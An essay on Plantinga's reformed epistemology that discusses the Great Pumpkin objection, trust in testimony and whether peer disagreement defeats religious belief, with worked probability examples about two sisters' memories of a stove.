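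### The Great Pumpkin

The oldest objection to Plantinga is that if belief in God can be properly basic, so can belief in astrology, or the belief that the Great Pumpkin returns every Halloween. Plantinga answers that someone who rejects a criterion doesn't have to accept everything it excluded. For example, a philosopher who rejects the positivists' criterion for which sentences are meaningful can still say that Lewis Carroll's line about the "slithy toves" is nonsense. Plantinga adds that God has given us a natural tendency to see his hand in the world, while there is no Great Pumpkin and no natural tendency to believe in one.

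This refutes the claim that Plantinga must approve of every belief. But only a theist will accept the difference he points to, and in 1990 Michael Martin used this to build a stronger objection. He argued that followers of voodoo, devil worshippers, people who think the Earth is flat and believers in fairies could all treat their own beliefs as basic and declare them rational by the standards of their communities.

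In *Son of Great Pumpkin?* (2000), Plantinga replies that it depends on what "rational" means. If it means blameless, people who grew up with voodoo and have heard the priests explain away every difficulty may well be rational, and he sees no harm in saying so. If it means warranted, the answer depends on where the beliefs came from. Suppose voodoo began in a confusion, or with people who wanted power, and parents then taught it to their children. Teachers can't pass on warrant they don't have. A child whose parents tell her that the stars are pinholes in a canvas doesn't know anything about the stars, however well her own mind is working. So the Christian philosopher might have warrant for claiming that her belief is properly basic while the voodoo philosopher has none, even though both reason in the same way.

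The reply is correct as far as it goes, but it rests on a supposition, and the voodoo philosopher can suppose the opposite. This is Keith DeRose's main criticism. *Default Agnosticism* quotes his worry that Plantinga's defence is "no better than" the one a "Pumpkinite" could give. Linda Zagzebski similarly objected in 2002 that if a belief is rational, reasonable people outside the community that holds it should in principle be able to recognise that it is.

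Plantinga answers that his defence works only for certain beliefs. It relies on God's power and his wish for us to know him, and nothing similar follows from the claim that the Earth is flat. He grants that Judaism, Islam and some forms of Hinduism and Buddhism could probably use it too.

However, a determined Pumpkinite can fill the gaps by saying that the Pumpkin designed human minds and gave a few sincere people a sense of its presence. If all of that is true, those people probably know that the Pumpkin exists. The additions make his story less probable, as the three heads did for the hippogriff, but they also make it easier to say that the belief has warrant if it is true. This status is therefore easy to get, and it answers only the charge that nobody could know the claim even if it were true. Our real objection to the Pumpkin is that its existence is wildly improbable and that it never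 appears on Halloween. Atheists have to make that sort of objection to God too, as Plantinga would agree.

Rival religions are harder to dismiss than the Pumpkin. When Pascal argued that it is prudent to bet on Christianity, Denis Diderot remarked that an imam could reason the same way. Aijaz (2023), in *The ‘Diderot Objection’ to Plantinga's Reformed Epistemology*, applies this remark to Plantinga. A Christian believes that Jesus was the son of God and a Muslim denies it. Each can say, perhaps correctly, that his belief has warrant if it is true, but only one of them is true. *Plantinga and the Great Pumpkin Revisited* therefore treats the Pumpkin objection as a problem about disagreement.

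### Being told

Someone who hears a believer say that God exists has not shared the believer's experience. Whether the statement alone is enough for her to know that God exists depends on what gives people a right to trust one another.

The American philosopher Tyler Burge proposed in 1993 that we may trust what people tell us by default. As Graham (2018) puts it in *Sincerity and the Reliability of Testimony*, Burge's *Acceptance Principle* entitles a person to accept an intelligible assertion "unless there are stronger reasons not to". A tourist told by a stranger that the museum is closed on Mondays may believe it without first checking the stranger's honesty. According to Graham and Pedersen (2020), in *Recent Work on Epistemic Entitlement*, Burge's entitlements come from the normal working of a reliable ability and don't require the person to have or use a reason. Unlike Wright's, they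 are entitlements to believe, so even a small child can have them.

Burge thought he could defend the principle without any evidence about how honest people are. Very roughly, he argued that a message that makes sense is a sign that a rational being produced it, and reason aims at truth, so the message is probably true. But a rational being may have excellent reasons to lie. Burge answered that a liar sets his own interests against reason's function of presenting the truth. Even if that is right, the tourist still doesn't know how often people lie. Graham also has doubts about Burge's defence that he considers significant. If the defence fails, the principle may still be right, but *Testimony, Memory and the Limits of the A Priori* points out that a general right to trust people has to be a priori unless it ultimately depends on evidence that they are reliable.

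*Reductionists*, who go back at least to David Hume, think that a hearer can know something from testimony only if she has positive reasons to think the testimony reliable. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* defines their view, these reasons can't ultimately rest on testimony themselves, and she must have no undefeated reason to think the testimony false. This explains why it would be foolish to believe every caller who claims to be from the bank. But a three-year-old has no such positive reasons and still seems to learn a great deal from her parents, and even adults have personally checked only a tiny part of what they have heard.

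The dispute matters less for adults than it seems to, because most adults have often followed a stranger's directions to the right place, and so have evidence that strangers are reliable about directions. But that is little evidence that strangers are reliable about God. A reductionist will want evidence that people who report a sense of God's presence are usually right about it, which the critics doubt. On Burge's view, a girl in a village where everyone believes in God may accept what the villagers tell her without such evidence. If her elders know that God exists, she may come to know it too.

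She loses this default when she meets people who deny what she believes. Plantinga gives an example in *Son of Great Pumpkin?*. A friend tells you that he spent the summer in the Grand Tetons, and you believe him without inferring it from anything. Then his wife says that he was in the Wind Rivers, which he always confuses with the Tetons. The next time you meet him, he talks at length about Gannett Peak, which is in the Wind Rivers. You now have good reason to stop believing his statement about the Tetons.

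If his wife had merely contradicted him, and you trusted them equally, their reports would have cancelled out, like those of the friends who disagreed about the zebra. But she explained his mistake, and the talk of Gannett Peak supported her, so you can deny that he was in the Tetons. For the girl from the village, the reports usually do cancel out. The dissenters contradict her elders, and each side rejects the other's explanation of its error. She can no longer rely on Burge's principle to believe either side.

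### Disagreement as a defeater

The believer herself may not have relied on anyone's word, but basic beliefs have defeaters too. Plantinga mentions someone who seems to see a sheep in a field until the owner tells him there are no sheep there, only a dog that looks like one from a distance. The owner gives him a reason to think his belief is false and a reason not to trust how the animal looks. The logician Gottlob Frege took it as basic that every condition determines a set of things that satisfy it, and gave this up when Russell derived a contradiction from it.

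A neighbour who says only "There is no God" offers no such contradiction. His denial might still be a defeater, because it shows that at least one of two apparently sensible people is mistaken.

According to *conciliatory* views, people should become much less confident in a belief when someone who is as likely to be right disagrees with them. The philosopher David Christensen gave the standard example in 2007. Two friends with equally good records at mental arithmetic work out each diner's share of a bill, and one gets 43 dollars while the other gets 45. Suppose that each is right 90% of the time, independently of the other. In 100 dinners, both will be right at 81, only the first at nine, only the second at nine, and neither at one. If they give different answers whenever either is wrong, they disagree at 19 dinners, and the first friend is right at nine of those, or 47%, so he should no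 longer believe his own answer.

Adam Elga added an argument against favouring one's own side. If the first friend could assume at every such dinner that he was probably right, he could conclude after many dinners that he is better at arithmetic than his friend. That would be absurd, because he has never checked an answer. Christensen concludes that people should judge an opponent's reliability on grounds independent of the disputed question, which rules out reasoning such as "She must have slipped, because the answer is 43."

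*Steadfast* views allow a person to keep her belief, at least sometimes. In Thomas Kelly's best argument for this, two people start from the same evidence, which makes a claim 20% probable. Anna weighs it correctly and arrives at 20%, while Boris weighs it badly and arrives at 80%. If they split the difference, both end up at 50%, and Boris's mistake counts as much as Anna's correct reasoning. A conciliatory philosopher can reply that Anna can't tell from her own reasoning that she is the one who got it right. But Kelly is surely correct that the original evidence still counts when somebody misreads it.

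His argument is less helpful when two people disagree and neither cites any evidence, since neither has weighed anything well or badly. Each can only appeal to something that the other lacks. Van Inwagen once did this in a dispute about free will with David Lewis, who knew all the same arguments and drew the opposite conclusion. Van Inwagen's best guess was that he had some insight that he couldn't communicate and that Lewis lacked. Perhaps he did, but Lewis could have guessed the same about himself.

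Plantinga's most persuasive example, from 1986, is about a professor whom everyone suspects of stealing an embarrassing letter. He had a motive and opportunity, and a trustworthy colleague reports seeing him near the office. But he spent the afternoon walking alone in the woods, and he remembers it clearly. His colleagues should think he is probably guilty, yet he knows he isn't, and it would be absurd for him to give up this belief because he can't convince them.

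This shows that a person can know something she can't show to anyone else, and that a basic belief can survive strong evidence against it. It is less clear that the example helps the believer in God. The professor's colleagues agree that people can usually remember what they did that afternoon, and suspect him of lying rather than forgetting. They would accept that, if he is telling the truth, he knows what he did. The believer's neighbour doesn't doubt her sincerity, but doubts that a sense of God exists. If she answers that God gave her one and that his isn't working, she relies on the belief they disagree about. *Critical Examination of Plantinga's Defense* argues that Plantinga's reply to religious pluralism is either objectionably circular or highly implausible.

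Christensen's requirement runs into difficulty when an opponent disputes nearly everything. Someone who argues with a radical sceptic has no neutral way to judge which of them is more reliable. It would be odd if she had to give up her beliefs for that reason, since she also has no neutral reason to think the sceptic is as reliable as she is. Disagreement is a strong defeater when we have good reason to think the other person is about as likely to be right, as with the restaurant bill. Theists and atheists often disagree about so much else that it is hard to say whether they have such a reason.

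### Two sisters and a stove

Ruth and Clara spent their childhood summers in their grandmother's house, which has since burned down. Ruth remembers that the stove stood to the left of the kitchen door, and Clara remembers, just as vividly, that it stood to the right. Neither can offer a photograph or anything else beyond her memory to support her belief. In fact the stove was on the left. Ruth's memory is accurate, but Clara has mixed up the kitchen with a neighbour's.

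Before the sisters compare their memories, Ruth knows where the stove was. Her belief is true and comes from a memory that is reliable and working properly, so both reliabilists and Plantinga can count it as knowledge. Clara has been no more careless than Ruth, but she doesn't know where the stove was, because her belief is false.

When Ruth and Clara discover that they disagree, a steadfast philosopher can say that Ruth still knows, since nothing has happened to her memory. A conciliatory one will say that the disagreement is a defeater and that she should suspend judgement. The conciliatory answer seems better here. Ruth has always thought Clara's memory of the house as good as her own, and if she keeps her belief only because it seems right to her, Clara could keep hers for the same reason. Ruth would still know if she had a separate reason to trust her own memory more, such as Clara having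 been much younger at the time.

Neither sister can show that she is right, before or after they talk. A cousin who has never seen the house hears both and has no reason to trust one more than the other. Their reports cancel out, and a stove is about as likely to be on one side of a door as the other, so he should suspend judgement.

It would be different if the sisters disagreed about something unusual. Suppose Ruth correctly remembers that their grandmother kept a parrot, Clara is sure that she didn't, and about one household in a hundred had one. The reports again cancel out, so the cousin should think there is a 1% chance that there was a parrot. He should deny that there was one, even though Ruth knew that there was until Clara contradicted her. So somebody may know a claim that a reasonable listener ought to deny, but that possibility gives the listener no reason to believe it.

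The cousin can do better if he finds an album with pictures of the other rooms. He asks the sisters 20 questions that the pictures can settle, and Ruth gets 18 right while Clara gets 12. If each sister is as reliable about the kitchen as about the other rooms, and their errors are independent, Ruth's report favours the left by 9 to 1 and Clara's favours the right by 3 to 2. Together they favour the left by 6 to 1, so the cousin should be about 86% confident that the stove was on the left. Ruth can now regain her confidence too, although nobody has found any new trace of the stove. If five more relatives then say that it was on the right, but they all heard it from Clara, the cousin should not change his confidence.

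Believers and atheists have nothing like the album for testing a sense of God. They would need a list of facts about God that both sides accept and that someone could check without using that sense. A listener who has heard sincere people on both sides therefore has to rely on the arguments and on how probable God's existence was before anyone spoke.
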